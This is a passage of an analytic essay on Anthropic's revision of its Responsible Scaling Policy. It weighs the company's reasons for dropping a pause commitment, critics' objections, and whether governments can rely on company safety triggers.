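The new policy also added requirements. Anthropic has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also has to publish safety goals and say whether it has met them, though it doesn't treat the goals as binding.

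The company gives three main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Second, governments acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting its models from the most capable state hackers.

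Anthropic adds that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive similarly saw no sense in making promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The ambiguity of the tests is a weak reason to drop a pause, since a company could respond by pausing earlier, while the evidence is still unclear. The argument about competitors is stronger, but it depends on what they would do. If they kept going at full speed, Anthropic could lose its influence by pausing and do little to reduce the danger. But a pause could greatly reduce the danger if it led governments to act or other companies to slow down. Anthropic accepted that the situation it feared hadn't yet arisen, so nobody could test the argument against experience.

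The company could also have planned for this problem in 2023. It says it already expected that some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible to achieve on its own, and hoped that governments would help by then. Its plan therefore depended on that help, with a promise to pause if the help didn't come. When governments didn't act as it had hoped, the company changed the promise.

Many critics think this broke a commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. A commenter in an online discussion of the change says Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to him as an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. If people took jobs there, invested or held back criticism because of the promise, the company benefited from it before withdrawing it.

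In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky defends the revision in a personal capacity. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, and says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version if he had expected changes to be so hard to make. This is a real drawback of holding companies strictly to early promises, especially those written when AI systems were still mostly chatbots. Collingridge would also have favoured rules that people can correct. But a promise to pause is useful mainly because it applies when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company will find the best arguments for changing the promise.

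A company can make such changes more credible by deciding in advance who has to approve them and how much notice it must give. It can also let someone else judge whether a trigger has occurred, because a company that has to stop work when it reports a dangerous capability has a reason not to report one. Anthropic says it would probably be best for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. The Environment Agency has less reason to overlook a trigger, because it doesn't lose customers to competitors when it raises London's flood walls.

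Until such arrangements exist, a government that relies on a company's triggers should allow for the chance that the company will drop them. In the regret table, a 50% chance of this would raise the staged plan's expected loss under early arrival from 4 to 7, halfway between the loss with working triggers and the loss with late ones. A planner who gives late arrival a 10% chance should then commit early if early arrival is more than about 34% likely, rather than more than 60%.
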